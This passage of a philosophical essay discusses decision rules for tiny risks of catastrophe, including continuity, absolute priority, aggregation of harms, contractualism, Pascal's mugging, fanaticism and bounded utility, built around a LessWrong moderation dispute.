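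In the five-outcome example, b is exactly as good as a gamble on a with a 1-in-3 risk of c. If d replaces c, the risk has to fall to 1 in 7 to keep the gamble exactly as good as b, and if e replaces d, it has to fall to 1 in 15. These figures assume expected utility, with each step down twice as bad as the one before it, but the argument requires only that some lower risk compensates for each worse outcome. By transitivity, b is then exactly as good as a gamble between a and the disaster. A matching principle, on which making the good outcome one step better can compensate for a higher risk of the bad one, extends the result to any three outcomes.

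Stefánsson then looks for weaker axioms that let a person refuse to risk catastrophe for a small gain. He sets a threshold below which outcomes count as catastrophic and applies the easy trade-offs and the downward replacements only to outcomes above it, so the chain stops before it reaches a catastrophe. He also adds an axiom called *distance continuity*, which allows a break-even risk of catastrophe only if the possible gain is large enough.

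Stefánsson's example has ten outcomes, ranked from 1, the worst, to 10, the best. Only outcome 1 is catastrophic, and a gain is large enough to justify risking it only if it spans at least seven ranks. Three gains qualify: from 2 to 9, from 2 to 10 and from 3 to 10. A society facing outcome 3 would therefore accept some small risk of catastrophe for a chance of outcome 10, but a society facing outcome 4 or 9 would accept no such risk, because outcome 10 is fewer than seven ranks higher. Among outcomes 2 to 10, all the usual trade-offs hold. He admits that counting ranks may be a poor measure of distance, since some neighboring outcomes may be much further apart in value than others.

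These axioms are consistent with each other, but not with substitution. Suppose, as the axioms allow, that outcome 9 is exactly as good as outcome 10 with a 1-in-100 risk of outcome 2, and that outcome 2 is exactly as good as outcome 10 with a 1-in-100 risk of catastrophe. Substitution then implies that outcome 9 is exactly as good as outcome 10 with a 1-in-10,000 risk of catastrophe, which the axioms rule out. So only people who, like Stefánsson, are willing to give up independence can accept the threshold.

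They also have to decide what counts as a catastrophe. Stefánsson takes one definition from the philosopher Martin Peterson, under which an outcome is a catastrophe if its utility is at or below some fixed level. Austria mourned for two days after a train accident at Kaprun killed 155 people, although more people than that die on Austrian roads in an ordinary year. If a higher speed limit caused 155 extra deaths, a government might treat them as a single outcome and call it a catastrophe, but it would probably not do so for 155 deaths in unrelated crashes. Peterson also proved that a special aversion to catastrophes, as he defines them, conflicts with principles even weaker than those of expected utility. Human extinction, at least, is a catastrophe on any reasonable definition.

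### If avoiding catastrophe had absolute priority

The counterexamples to continuity all compare a gamble with the certainty of avoiding catastrophe. Nobody in the 2010 dispute could offer that certainty, because humanity faced some risk of extinction whether or not a moderator deleted a comment. To settle the case, someone who judges a safe world better than any gamble with extinction would therefore still need a rule for comparing one risk of extinction with another.

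The simplest view is *absolute priority*, also called lexical priority because it ranks options the way a dictionary orders words. One compares options first by their probability of catastrophe and considers everything else only to break ties. Bostrom's "maxipok" rule, to maximize the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, has this form if applied strictly, though Bostrom proposed it as a rule of thumb.

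Under absolute priority, the vow is wrong, even if the probability is only 10⁻¹⁵ or 10⁻³⁰ and no matter how many comments are at stake. This is equivalent to making D infinite in the break-even rule, so that h/D is zero.

Giving absolute priority to avoiding extinction also means overriding harms far more serious than a deleted comment. Suppose the man in Psychohistorian's story throws away his dice and sets out to murder the driver's 150 friends and relatives. If stopping him would raise the risk of extinction by 10⁻³⁰, absolute priority requires letting him carry on.

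Arrhenius and Rabinowicz explain why, once risk comes in, we can't avoid such results by giving priority only to something that is all or nothing. Survival seems to be all or nothing, since humanity either survives or doesn't, but the probability of survival can take any value between zero and one. If survival has priority, an option that makes it very slightly less probable still loses, whatever else that option offers.

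Almost any act might change that probability slightly. Driving to a shop burns some fuel, and a phone call might delay someone who is about to notice a fault in a laboratory. Two options would almost never carry exactly the same probability, so pain, poverty and ordinary deaths would hardly ever affect a decision. In the forum dispute, Yudkowsky would have to delete a comment if deleting it prevented slightly more risk than the vow added, and leave it up if deleting it prevented slightly less.

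Gustafsson (2022) argues in *Money-Pump Arguments* that someone who rejects continuity because no risk of the worst outcome is acceptable would pay some fixed amount, say $10, to remove that risk. They would pay this whether the risk was one in a million or one in 10³⁰, so a trader could collect the money for doing practically nothing. A money pump makes people pay for something they could have kept for free. This scheme is only "almost" a money pump because the buyer does get a tiny reduction in risk.

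A defender of absolute priority could reply that the sacrifice is justified if the worst outcome is infinitely bad. Gustafsson considers this reply in the reverse case, where a person makes a sacrifice for a tiny chance of the best outcome. If the difference in value is infinite, the person should presumably give up any finite amount for the smallest improvement in the odds. Gustafsson thinks this looks fanatical but concedes that an infinite difference may justify it. His argument therefore can't refute someone who sincerely believes that extinction is infinitely bad. But that person would have to spend everything on reductions in risk too small to detect. Stefánsson is sympathetic to refusing a risk of catastrophe for small gains, but finds it too extreme to refuse one however large the gain.

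One can also depart from expected utility in the opposite direction, by treating every risk below some threshold as zero. This also violates continuity. If the threshold is 1 in 100,000, a gamble with a slightly smaller risk of extinction is better than a nuisance, but a gamble with exactly that risk is vastly worse. There is therefore no probability of extinction at which the gamble and the nuisance are equally bad.

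The table shows whether saving a $10 comment is worth the added risk under each rule. It uses the earlier price of $96 billion for a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone alive in 2010.

| Added risk of extinction | Expected utility | Absolute priority | Ignoring risks below 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | No | No | No |
| 1 in a million (the vow) | No | No | Yes |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | No (expected cost $96) | No | Yes |
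| 10⁻¹⁷ | Yes (expected cost 96 cents) | No | Yes |

In this example, absolute priority and expected utility give different answers only for risks below about 10⁻¹⁶. If the stake were 150 lives instead of $10, they would differ for much larger risks too. Ignoring small risks gives a different answer from expected utility for the vow itself, because the 6,790 expected deaths then count as zero.

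## Can many trivial harms outweigh one terrible harm?

The vow's 6,790 expected deaths are the sum of tiny risks to billions of people. *Aggregation* means adding up harms to different people, so that many small harms can outweigh a large one. Anyone who rejects aggregation can deny that the figure measures how bad the vow was. The philosophical dispute started with harms that are certain to happen. Yudkowsky himself wrote the example that is best known on LessWrong.

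### Specks, headaches and a life

In *Torture vs. Dust Specks* (30 October 2007), Yudkowsky asked readers whether they would rather torture one person for fifty years or put a speck of dust in the eye of each of 3^^^3 people. That number is a tower of about 7.6 trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below. Yudkowsky ruled out side effects such as car crashes, so the specks cause only a moment's irritation.

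Yudkowsky chose the torture. In a follow-up, *The "Intuitions" Behind "Utilitarianism"* (2008), he argues that harming two people is exactly twice as bad as harming one in the same way, because how much one person's harm matters doesn't depend on what happens to others far away. If a speck has a disutility of s and the torture a disutility of T, then N specks are worse than the torture if N is greater than T/s. He chose an N so large that nobody needs to estimate T/s. He also distrusts the feeling that the torture must be worse, because people handle quantities badly. In one study, people would pay only 28% more to protect all 57 wilderness areas in Ontario than to protect one.

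The philosopher Alastair Norcross had already defended a similar conclusion in *Comparing Harms* (1997), without assuming that harms add up so exactly. In his example, a vast number of people have fairly minor headaches that will last another hour unless someone kills an innocent person. Norcross argues that anyone who judges acts purely by their outcomes should accept that the killing is permissible for some finite number of headaches. He reasons that enough headaches are worse than one sprained ankle, enough sprained ankles are worse than one broken ankle, and so on, until some number of mutilations is worse than one death. In a shorter version, one death is less bad than a million broken legs, which are less bad than ten billion mild headaches, so by transitivity one death is less bad than the headaches.

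In *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) uses almost imperceptible steps. Boiling one person in 200-degree water is torture, but he argues that boiling 100 people in water at 199.99 degrees is surely worse. Each further step lowers the temperature by another 0.01 degrees and multiplies the number of people by 100. If the temperatures are in Fahrenheit, it takes 9,000 steps to reach an uncomfortably hot bath at 110 degrees. The number of people then has 18,001 digits, but is still far smaller than 3^^^3.

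*Parfit on Aggregation and Iteration* (2012) discusses the philosopher Derek Parfit's argument from repetition. Suppose that a million and one people each face a year of pain, and that you can spare any one of them by giving each of the others a minute of pain. Someone who refuses to add up the minutes will spare one person, then another, and eventually everyone. Each person then suffers a million minutes of pain, or 694 days, instead of a year. The argument assumes that the value of sparing one person does not depend on whether anyone spares the others, and one reader suggested that opponents of aggregation might deny this. They could also reply that the minutes add up here only because they all fall on the same people, whereas nobody in Yudkowsky's case gets more than one speck.

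### Where the chain might break

The classic counterexample comes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's 1998 book *What We Owe to Each Other*. In Dougherty's retelling in *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance* (2013), a worker has fallen onto electric cables in a television studio and is in agony. If you turn off the power to free the worker, billions of people will miss the climax of the World Cup final. Scanlon thinks you should turn it off no matter how many people are watching.

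One explanation is the separateness of persons. Curran (2025) argues in *Longtermism and aggregation* that combining the viewers' disappointments into one huge complaint presupposes someone who experiences them all, and no such person exists. But nobody experiences two people's deaths either, and most people would still save two lives rather than one. Taken strictly, the idea leads to *no aggregation*, the view that numbers never count. Francis (2024) objects in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* that we then could not prefer saving a million people from a broken left leg to saving one person from two broken legs.

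Those who think the torture is a worse outcome than any number of specks must find a fault in the chain. Dorsey (2009), in *Headaches, lives and value*, holds that no number of headaches is as bad as the loss of a good life. Norcross replies that if death alone is worse than any number of lesser harms, one death is worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe. He finds it even less plausible that the cutoff falls between two lesser injuries.

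Temkin imagines a series of very long lives, beginning with one that contains two years of torture. In each later life the pain is slightly milder but lasts twice as long, until the last life contains about 32 million years of a mildly annoying hangnail. Temkin thinks each life is worse than the one before it, yet that the first is worse than the last, so he rejects transitivity. He explains that a hangnail's badness can never exceed 1 however long it lasts, while two years of torture might score 7. Norcross points out that if every life is worse than the one before, the scores must keep rising from 7, so they cannot end at 1 or lower.

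A commenter on Bentham's Bulldog's post compared trivial harms to radio waves. A trillion radio waves cannot knock an electron loose, though a single gamma ray can, and a trillion irritations may likewise never amount to agony. This is true but beside the point, because the claim is that the specks are worse in total than the agony, not that they produce it, just as a million broken legs can be worse than a death without killing anyone.

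### Letting some harms count and not others

Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, tries to accommodate two common judgments. Many people would save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden rather than save one person from death, but would save one person from death rather than save any number of people from a very minor harm. In his theory, a form of *partial aggregation*, everyone with something at stake has a claim to help. *On Limited Aggregation* explains that a claim is stronger the more the person would gain and the worse off they would otherwise be. A claim counts only if it is strong enough relative to the strongest claim competing with it. We then add up the claims that count on each side and satisfy those with the greater total strength.

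So headaches count against a sprained ankle but not against a death. This creates a problem, because the theory can recommend preventing a million broken legs rather than one death, ten billion headaches rather than the broken legs, and the death rather than the headaches. Privitera (2017) argues in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?* that Voorhoeve fails to solve the problems such cycles create.

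In *The relevance view*, Mann defends this kind of theory against another objection, from the philosopher Patrick Tomlin, that it violates plausible requirements of consistency. Suppose you can either relieve a billion headaches or mend one broken leg, and the headaches are serious enough to count against the leg and together outweigh it. If each option would also save a different person from death, the headaches are too minor to count against a death, but the broken leg is not, so the side with the leg wins. Adding the same claim to both sides has reversed the decision. Voorhoeve's theory matches most people's judgments in simple cases better than its rivals do, but this result is hard to justify to the billion people with headaches.

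### Turning numbers into chances

Another argument for choosing the torture starts from what each person would want for themselves. The blogger David MacIver, in *Large scale utilitarianism and dust motes*, doesn't generally accept the kind of utilitarianism behind Yudkowsky's answer, but this argument persuaded him. Let N be the number of people who would otherwise get a speck. The argument needs four claims:

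1. Each of the N people would rather face a 1-in-N chance of torture than get a speck for certain.
2. If everyone would rather have one prospect than another, it is better overall.
3. Giving everyone a separate 1-in-N chance is about as bad as torturing one person picked at random.
4. Torturing someone picked at random is as bad as torturing a particular person.

It follows that one torture is less bad than N specks.

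Preferring the gamble to the speck is easy to accept when N is unimaginably large. MacIver writes that even if someone replaced every annoyance like the speck in your life with a 1-in-N chance of torture, you would be more likely to die of a heart attack just before an asteroid landed on your head. Only people who give absolute priority to avoiding torture would still choose the speck.

But people may also care about others. A contributor to *Revisiting torture vs dust specks* thinks that anyone who could save someone else from fifty years of torture by accepting a speck obviously should. If all N people feel this way, they may all prefer the specks, but that doesn't show that the specks are less bad in total. A million people might each gladly give £1 to save a stranger from losing £1,000, but if all of them had to pay, together they would lose £1 million.

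Giving each person a separate small chance of being tortured produces one expected victim, as does torturing one person chosen at random. With separate chances, there is about a 37% probability that nobody is tortured, 37% that exactly one person is, and 26% that two or more are. MacIver is basically indifferent between this and a single certain victim.

He is more worried about the step from a random victim to a particular one. He notes that in practice the victims tend to come from a specific group that others find convenient to persecute repeatedly. An argument that relies on everyone having the same chance of being the victim doesn't support treating a group this way.

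The most doubtful step in the argument is from what everyone prefers to what is better overall. When I accept a risk to avoid a nuisance, I am the one who gains or suffers. When N people accept a lottery with one loser, somebody is certain to suffer horribly, and everyone agrees only because nobody knows who it will be. Once the draw has taken place, the loser has every reason to object. But forbidding the lottery for the loser's sake overrides the wishes of everyone, including the loser.

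### The same argument with an antidote

Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, argues from small risks of death to a conclusion about headaches, using much smaller numbers. In Dougherty's reconstruction, five million people have headaches, and each can drive to a pharmacy for a painkiller at a one-in-a-million risk of death. It is better that they all drive than that they all have headaches for a day. It would be better still if one person died and nobody else was in danger, because the drives cause five expected deaths and there is less than a 1% chance that everyone survives. So one death is better than five million day-long headaches.

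Someone who thinks morality is about more than good outcomes can reject this argument, since it depends on the transitivity of "better than". Dougherty therefore designed a version that uses only claims about what one may do. You may drive a friend to the airport to spare them the subway, or serve them raw fish, even though each slightly raises their risk of death. Dougherty shows that permitting such risks conflicts with the view that it is wrong to cure many headaches instead of saving a life.

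In his example, someone in the next room has swallowed a poison that will give them a headache and then kill them. You can bring one of two antidotes. The reliable one will certainly save the person's life but won't cure the headache. The chancy one has a one-in-a-billion chance of doing nothing, but otherwise it will both save the person's life and cure the headache. If you may take such tiny risks, you may bring the chancy antidote.

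Now a new patient arrives every day. The risk to each is still one in a billion and does not depend on earlier patients, so if you may bring the chancy antidote once, you may bring it every time. After ten billion patients, the chance that at least one has died is over 99.99%. With enough patients, it is nearly certain that about one in every billion has died and that the rest have been cured of their headaches. Dougherty argues that if you may make this result nearly certain, you may also bring it about, and so you may cure 999,999,999 headaches instead of saving a life.

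One response is to allow the risk once but not so often that a death becomes likely. Parfit wrote in 1984 that we should not ignore a small chance when we will take it a very large number of times. Dougherty compares this to someone who has left home and wonders whether the gas is on. Today's decision about going back depends only on today's risk and today's convenience, so if the conveniences together are not worth the risks together, no single one is worth its risk. This conflicts with the view that not going back is fine once but not every day. Lazar, in *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, raises the same problem for people who would relieve many headaches rather than remove one small risk of death but would not let the headaches outweigh a life.

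Dougherty takes no side on which belief to abandon. Our intuitions about a billion people and about one-in-a-billion risks may both be unreliable. Giving up our intuitions about such risks would rule out giving lifts to the airport, eating raw fish and kissing anyone who might catch something. Norcross makes a similar point about speed limits. A national limit of 50 miles per hour would save many American lives, and the main benefit of driving faster is convenience, yet most people think there is no duty to impose that limit. These examples make aggregation much harder to reject than it seems when we think only about torture.

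### One risk shared by everyone

Dougherty's argument works because many small, independent risks add up to a near certainty. The vow's 6.79 billion risks do not add up this way because they are perfectly correlated. Each person faces a one-in-a-million chance of death (one micromort), but either nobody dies or everybody does. If the risks were independent, between 6,500 and 7,100 people would almost certainly die.

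Norcross's argument feels different when the risks are correlated. Suppose the choice is between one certain death and a one-in-a-million chance that five million people all die. The expected number of deaths in the second option is still five, but that option is very unlikely to kill anyone, and many people would probably prefer to save the one. If only the number of deaths matters, expected utility gives the same answer as before.

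Humanity can only become extinct once, so repeating the vow on Earth isn't quite like treating a series of patients. But Bentham's Bulldog retells an argument by the philosopher Michael Huemer in which identical choices are made in distant galaxies that can't affect one another. Imagine a million Earths, each saving one comment at a one-in-a-million risk of extinction. On average, one Earth would lose its 6.79 billion people for a million comments, or 6,790 lives per comment. Repeating the antidote, by comparison, would take one life per billion headaches. Even a firm opponent of aggregation would reject the exchange of lives for comments. If it is wrong for the million Earths together, and they don't affect one another, then it is presumably wrong for each.

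Correlation may make an even bigger difference than this. Dougherty assumes that one death does not affect how bad another is, and he excludes cases such as the deaths of the last two males of a species. Human extinction is an extreme example of the cases he excludes if the loss of future people matters.

### Complaints before and after the event

Scanlon's moral theory, contractualism, requires us to be able to justify our actions to each person they affect. It therefore compares individual complaints instead of adding them up. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* notes that this gives a clear answer when it is certain that one person will die and others will have headaches, but a less clear one when nobody knows what will happen.

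On the *ex ante* version, defended by philosophers such as Johann Frick, one identifies each person by name and discounts the harm by their chance of suffering it. On the *ex post* version, one identifies people by what happens to them, such as "whoever dies", even if nobody yet knows who that is. Curran explains that one then discounts these complaints by how unlikely it is that anyone will suffer the harm. The three cases below all have 6,790 expected deaths but produce very different complaints.

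| Who is in danger | Chance that nobody dies | Ex ante complaints | Ex post complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,790 named people, certain to die | None | 6,790 against certain death | 6,790 against certain death |
| 6.79 billion people with independent risks | Practically none | 6.79 billion against one micromort | About 6,790 against almost certain death |
| 6.79 billion people with one shared risk (the vow) | 99.9999% | 6.79 billion against one micromort | 6.79 billion against a one-in-a-million chance of death |

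Francis objects to the ex ante version by imagining a lottery that will select 800 of eight million New Yorkers to die. You can save either those 800 or Ted, a Californian who will otherwise certainly die. Each New Yorker has only a 1-in-10,000 chance of being selected, so if such small risks don't count against a certain death, you must save Ted. Frick accepts that this looks wrong but replies that people's complaints are only one part of morality, since we also have reasons to make people better off. Francis answers that those reasons would then need their own rule for when harms add up, which is the problem the theory was supposed to solve.

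Dougherty gives a case where the ex ante version permits too much. A billion people have swallowed the poison, and a roulette wheel will distribute the antidotes at random. You can make a billion doses that save lives but leave the headaches, or one fewer dose of an antidote that also cures the headaches. If a one-in-a-billion risk of death is worth taking to cure a headache, the second option is in everyone's interest beforehand, but it guarantees that one person dies. Dougherty thinks choosing it is clearly wrong, though he concedes that some people, especially those who make health policy, come to see such cases differently on reflection.

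The ex post version seems to forbid too much. Francis describes a vaccine that would protect a hundred million children from a serious but non-fatal disease, but would give each child an independent one-in-a-million chance of dying. Vaccination may be in every child's interest, yet about a hundred children will die, and each death outweighs any one child's protection. Francis doesn't find this objection decisive, because vaccination turns out to be against the interests of the children who die. He thinks a deeper fault is that the ex post version fails to respect the separateness of persons.

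Neither version gives much weight to a small risk of shared catastrophe when someone else faces certain death. In Curran's example, a philanthropist can either pay for treatment that will save ten patients or fund AI security research that halves a one-in-a-million risk of death for each of a country's 100 million people. The research saves 50 lives in expectation, but Curran argues that the people it would protect have extremely weak claims on either version. Francis disagrees about such cases. He would remove a 1-in-10,000 risk that eight million New Yorkers all die rather than save a hundred Texans from certain death, because the harm each New Yorker might suffer is as serious as the harm facing each Texan.

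This disagreement doesn't matter much for the vow, because the competing claim is only a nuisance. If people can complain about a risk at all, money is a rough measure of their complaints. A micromort costs an American about $14.20, and the deleted comment was worth $10 to its author. Without aggregation, the vow is only slightly worse than a deletion, and if the comment had been worth $20, saving it would have justified a one-in-a-million risk of killing everyone. Partial aggregation avoids this absurd result. A micromort is serious enough to count against a $10 nuisance, so all 6.79 billion complaints are added together, and the vow comes out about as badly as it does under expected utility.

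## Do large enough stakes always outweigh a small probability?

The vow has such low expected utility because 6.79 billion lives make up for a one-in-a-million chance. Perhaps a larger number of lives could make up for any probability, however small. Yudkowsky turned this worry into an example in his 2007 post *Pascal's Mugging*, three years before his dispute with waitingforgodel. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people using "magic powers from outside the Matrix" (quoted in LessWrong's *Pascal's mugging*).

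The name "Pascal's mugging" comes from Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that any chance of an infinite reward in heaven is worth a finite sacrifice. The mugger's stakes are finite but barely imaginable. Yudkowsky's dust specks numbered 3^^^3, which is a tower of exponents made of trillions of threes. To reach the mugger's number, 3^^^^3, one would build a tower of 3^^^3 threes, then another with as many threes as the value of that tower, and repeat this until there were about 3^^^3 towers.

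If preventing one death is worth $14.2 million, five dollars is a fair price for avoiding a 1-in-2.8-million chance of a death. With 3^^^^3 deaths at stake, refusing to pay makes sense only if the chance that the stranger is telling the truth is less than 1 in 2.8 million times 3^^^^3. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could justify so low a probability. Under common formal versions of Occam's razor, a hypothesis is less probable if it takes a longer computer program to describe. But a program that produces 3^^^^3 deaths need be only a few characters longer than one that produces a thousand, so its probability is only a little lower.

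In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) replaced the threat with a promise. His mugger has forgotten to bring a gun, so he asks Pascal to hand over his wallet in exchange for a magical reward tomorrow. Pascal values the wallet at one happy day and sees a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the man has magic powers and will keep his word. The mugger then offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days. The expected reward is 100 happy days, so Pascal hands over the wallet. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* points out that someone could deal with Yudkowsky's mugger by resolving to ignore all blackmail. That policy doesn't help against Bostrom's mugger, who offers a reward instead of making a threat.

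Pascal at first replies that bigger promises are less believable. He gives a 1-in-1,000 chance that the mugger would repay him 100 livres, and a much lower one that he would repay 20,000. The mugger gets around this by first asking Pascal how likely he is to keep any promise, however generous, and only then naming the reward. The economist Robin Hanson proposed a general defence, which Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging* calls a "leverage penalty". It lowers the probability we assign to any story in which one person's choice decides the fate of a huge number of others. Yudkowsky objected that the penalty could also make people dismiss such stories when there is good evidence for them.

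### Fanaticism and its opposite

*Fanaticism* is the thesis that any probability, however small, can outweigh any fixed gain or loss if the stakes are high enough. *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney 2023) defines it separately for gains and losses. The version for losses, negative fanaticism, holds that for any certain harm and any probability above zero, some possible outcome is so bad that rationality requires accepting the harm to avoid that probability of the outcome.

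Fanaticism implies that, for a given small probability, some catastrophe is bad enough to outweigh it, whereas continuity implies that, for a given catastrophe, some probability is small enough to make the risk acceptable. Fanaticism does not specify how bad the catastrophe must be, so it does not by itself settle whether extinction is bad enough at a probability of one in a million.

*Anti-fanaticism* is the opposite requirement. There must be some harm and some probability such that one would rather take a risk of that probability than suffer the harm for certain, however terrible the possible outcome. *Permissivism* denies both requirements.

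Whether expected utility theory leads to fanaticism depends on the utilities. Someone who maximizes *expected value* multiplies the probability of each outcome by an independent measure of how good or bad it is, such as the number of deaths. Someone who maximizes *expected utility* instead uses whatever utilities fit their preferences, and these need not be proportional to deaths.

Suppose a person's disutility is the square root of the number of deaths. For them, a 1% chance of 10,000 deaths is as bad as one certain death, because 0.01 × √10,000 = 1, although the expected number of deaths is 100. This person is still a fanatic, because square roots grow without limit. A one-in-a-million chance of a trillion deaths is also as bad as one certain death. Expected utility theory can avoid fanaticism only if utility has a limit.

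### Why accept it?

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) defends the view that large enough stakes can outweigh any probability above zero, however small. In its main example, someone with $2,000 can either buy bednets that will certainly prevent one death from malaria or fund speculative research into computers made of an exotic form of matter. The money has a tiny chance of making the research succeed and lead to infinitely many blissful lives. On this view, funding the research is better, even if the chance is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

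Wilkinson grants that this is counterintuitive but thinks intuitions about small probabilities deserve little trust. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1-in-100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1-in-a-million chance. In another, many people considered an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. If people misjudge probabilities of this size, their intuitions about a probability as small as 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ may also be unreliable.

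One argument for fanaticism proceeds by small steps. Beckstead and Thomas (2020), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one that gives ten years with probability 0.999. Next he offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the reward by ten and reduces the probability by only 0.1%, so each seems worth making. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket is good for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than a 1-in-10²¹ chance of working.

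The same reasoning applies to misery. Ten years of misery with probability 0.999 seem worse than one year for certain, and 100 years with probability 0.999² seem worse again. Repeating this step 50,000 times implies, by transitivity, that a chance of less than 1 in 10²¹ of 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ years of misery is worse than one certain year. Anyone who rejects this conclusion must give up transitivity or be what Beckstead and Thomas call "timid", which means holding that at some step no increase in the misery, however vast, can outweigh a 0.1% reduction in its probability.

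In the earlier chain about incomes, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz could point to a border between satisfactory and unsatisfactory incomes. No such border separates large probabilities from small ones, so it is harder to say which step of this chain to reject. Wilkinson still concedes that some people will find it easier to reject one of the steps than to accept fanaticism, and he has other arguments for them.

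Suppose someone would accept a nuisance to avoid a one-in-a-trillion chance of a great disaster, but would not accept 1,000 certain deaths to avoid the same chance of any disaster, however great. If the nuisance and the disaster both become worse by the same factor, until the nuisance is as bad as 1,000 deaths, this person's preference reverses, even though the probability and the ratio between the two harms have not changed. Wilkinson finds such reversals absurd where moral value is concerned.

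To avoid these reversals without accepting fanaticism, a person would have to hold that a one-in-a-trillion chance of disaster never justifies even the slightest certain harm. But then there must be two almost identical probabilities, between one in a trillion and certainty, such that no disaster at the lower one is worse than a pinprick at the higher one, which is very hard to believe. The reversals seem less absurd to ordinary intuition than Wilkinson suggests, since 1,000 certain deaths, unlike a nuisance, are a tragedy in themselves.

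Distant events pose another problem for opponents of fanaticism. Wilkinson argues that they must sometimes let a choice made today depend on how well life went in ancient Egypt, which nobody can now affect. Kosonen's *Tiny probabilities of great value* explains a related argument about a distant planet. A version with small numbers shows how it works.

Suppose a machine draws a number from 0 to 9, each equally likely, and that number of people die on the distant planet. On Earth, we must choose between one certain death and a gamble in which 11 people die if the number is 0 and nobody dies otherwise.

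| Number drawn | 0 | 1 | 2 | … | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths on the distant planet | 0 | 1 | 2 | … | 9 |
| Total if one person certainly dies here | 1 | 2 | 3 | … | 10 |
| Total if we take the gamble | 11 | 1 | 2 | … | 9 |

Both options give a 10% chance of each total from 1 to 9 deaths. In the remaining 10% of cases, the gamble leads to 11 deaths and the other option leads to 10, so the gamble is worse overall. If the distant planet should make no difference to our choice, the gamble is also worse when we consider Earth alone. With a million numbers instead of ten, the same reasoning shows that a one-in-a-million chance of 1,000,001 deaths is worse than one certain death. A long enough list of numbers gives a similar result for any probability.

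Another argument considers the risk to each individual. Imagine a million villages with a hundred people in each. Either a flood destroys one village chosen at random, or there is a one-in-a-million chance that a flood destroys them all. Each villager has a one-in-a-million chance of dying either way, so if only individual prospects matter, the two options are equally bad. The certain loss of a village is worse than one certain death, so the small chance of losing every village must be worse too. With enough villages, the same argument applies to a chance as small as we like.

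One can resist this argument by caring about how people's risks combine. It seems reasonable to prefer a 99.9999% chance that nobody dies to the certain death of a hundred people. But if the shared risk is extinction, the loss of future generations can make it the worse option.

### A gamble worse than any of its outcomes

Fanaticism has strange consequences of its own. In a *St Petersburg gamble*, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the stakes double with every toss. Suppose two people die if heads comes up on the first toss, four if it first comes up on the second, eight on the third, and so on. The probability halves each time, from 1/2 to 1/4 to 1/8, so each possibility adds one expected death, and the total is infinite. A person who minimizes expected deaths would rather have a trillion people die for certain, or any other finite number, than take this gamble, although it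 is sure to end with a finite number of deaths.

Beckstead and Thomas show that the problem doesn't depend on calculating expected value. A fanatic can find a disaster so bad that a 1/2 chance of it is worse than some starting harm, then another so bad that a 1/4 chance of it is worse than the first disaster, and so on. A gamble on the whole series is worse than every disaster in it.

Kosonen describes how to exploit someone who is fanatical about gains. The fanatic holds a gamble that creates 3, 5, 9 or more happy lives, always one more than the standard gamble. Once the coin has landed, they will pay $100 to exchange the result, whatever it is, for a fresh standard gamble. Because they foresee this, they pay $50 beforehand to make the exchange impossible. They end up with their original gamble and $50 less, though they could have kept the gamble for free by refusing every offer.

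This objection depends on a gamble with infinitely many possible outcomes and no limit on how good or bad they can be. Kosonen leaves open whether we can learn anything about finite gambles from such cases. Infinite gambles also damage the argument for fanaticism, because in them the principle that unaffected distant places don't matter contradicts the principle that an option with better chances of better results is better. A fanatic who relies on both principles must explain why the first holds only in some cases.

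Beckstead and Thomas add that anyone who accepts fanaticism will, on very weak assumptions, prefer any chance of an infinite reward to any finite reward. A fanatic will stop pursuing a finite reward if evidence makes it improbable enough, but will stop pursuing an infinite one only if it is proven impossible.

### Setting a limit on how bad things can get

Expected utility theorists can avoid fanaticism by adopting *bounded utility*, which limits how good or bad any outcome can be. If no outcome has a disutility above B, a probability shift p cannot have an expected disutility above p × B.

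Suppose nothing can be more than a million times as bad as a nuisance. If the nuisance has a disutility of 1, increasing the probability of catastrophe by one in a million has an expected disutility of at most 0.000001 × 1,000,000 = 1. The increase is therefore no worse than the nuisance, however terrible the catastrophe.

A limit of a million nuisances would excuse the vow, but it is far too low. At the American value of a statistical life, one death is 1.42 million times as bad as the loss of a $10 comment, so under this limit human extinction could be no worse than a single death. The next table shows the results for higher limits.

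| Nothing can be worse than | Most that a one-in-a-million shift can cost | Most that a shift of 1 in 10 quadrillion can cost |
|---|---|---|
| A million $10 nuisances | $10 | A billionth of a dollar |
| A million deaths | $14.2 million | About a seventh of a cent |
| The death of everyone alive in 2010 | $96 billion | $9.60 |

Even if nothing could be worse than a million deaths, the vow could be more than a million times as bad as a deletion. Under the highest limit, someone who gave Yudkowsky's mugger the same 1-in-10-quadrillion chance that Pascal gave Bostrom's mugger would have to hand over the five dollars. This illustrates Kosonen's point that a very high limit can still lead to choices that seem fanatical.

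Any limit also has a drawback, because further harm must count for less and less as the total approaches the limit. In an example from Beckstead and Thomas, a year of suffering for 10 billion people is already very close to the limit. Two gambles depend on the same coin toss. On heads, 10 billion people suffer for a year in the first gamble and 10⁸⁰ people in the second. On tails, one person has one enjoyable day in the first gamble and two in the second. The second gamble comes out better, because the extra enjoyable day counts for more than the suffering of the additional people.

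Bounded utility also makes distant events matter. Beckstead and Thomas observe that if the universe already contains enough good, lifting a billion people out of extreme poverty could have only trivial value. Bounded utility can also still favor some long shots. They imagine a utopia whose historians can't quite exclude a conspiracy to hide a horrible past. If the past was good, the world is so close to the upper limit that helping everyone alive adds almost nothing. An action that helps a few people only if the conspiracy theory is true may therefore be better than one that helps everyone alive only if it is false, even though the theory is almost certainly false.

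### Why anti-fanaticism leads in a circle

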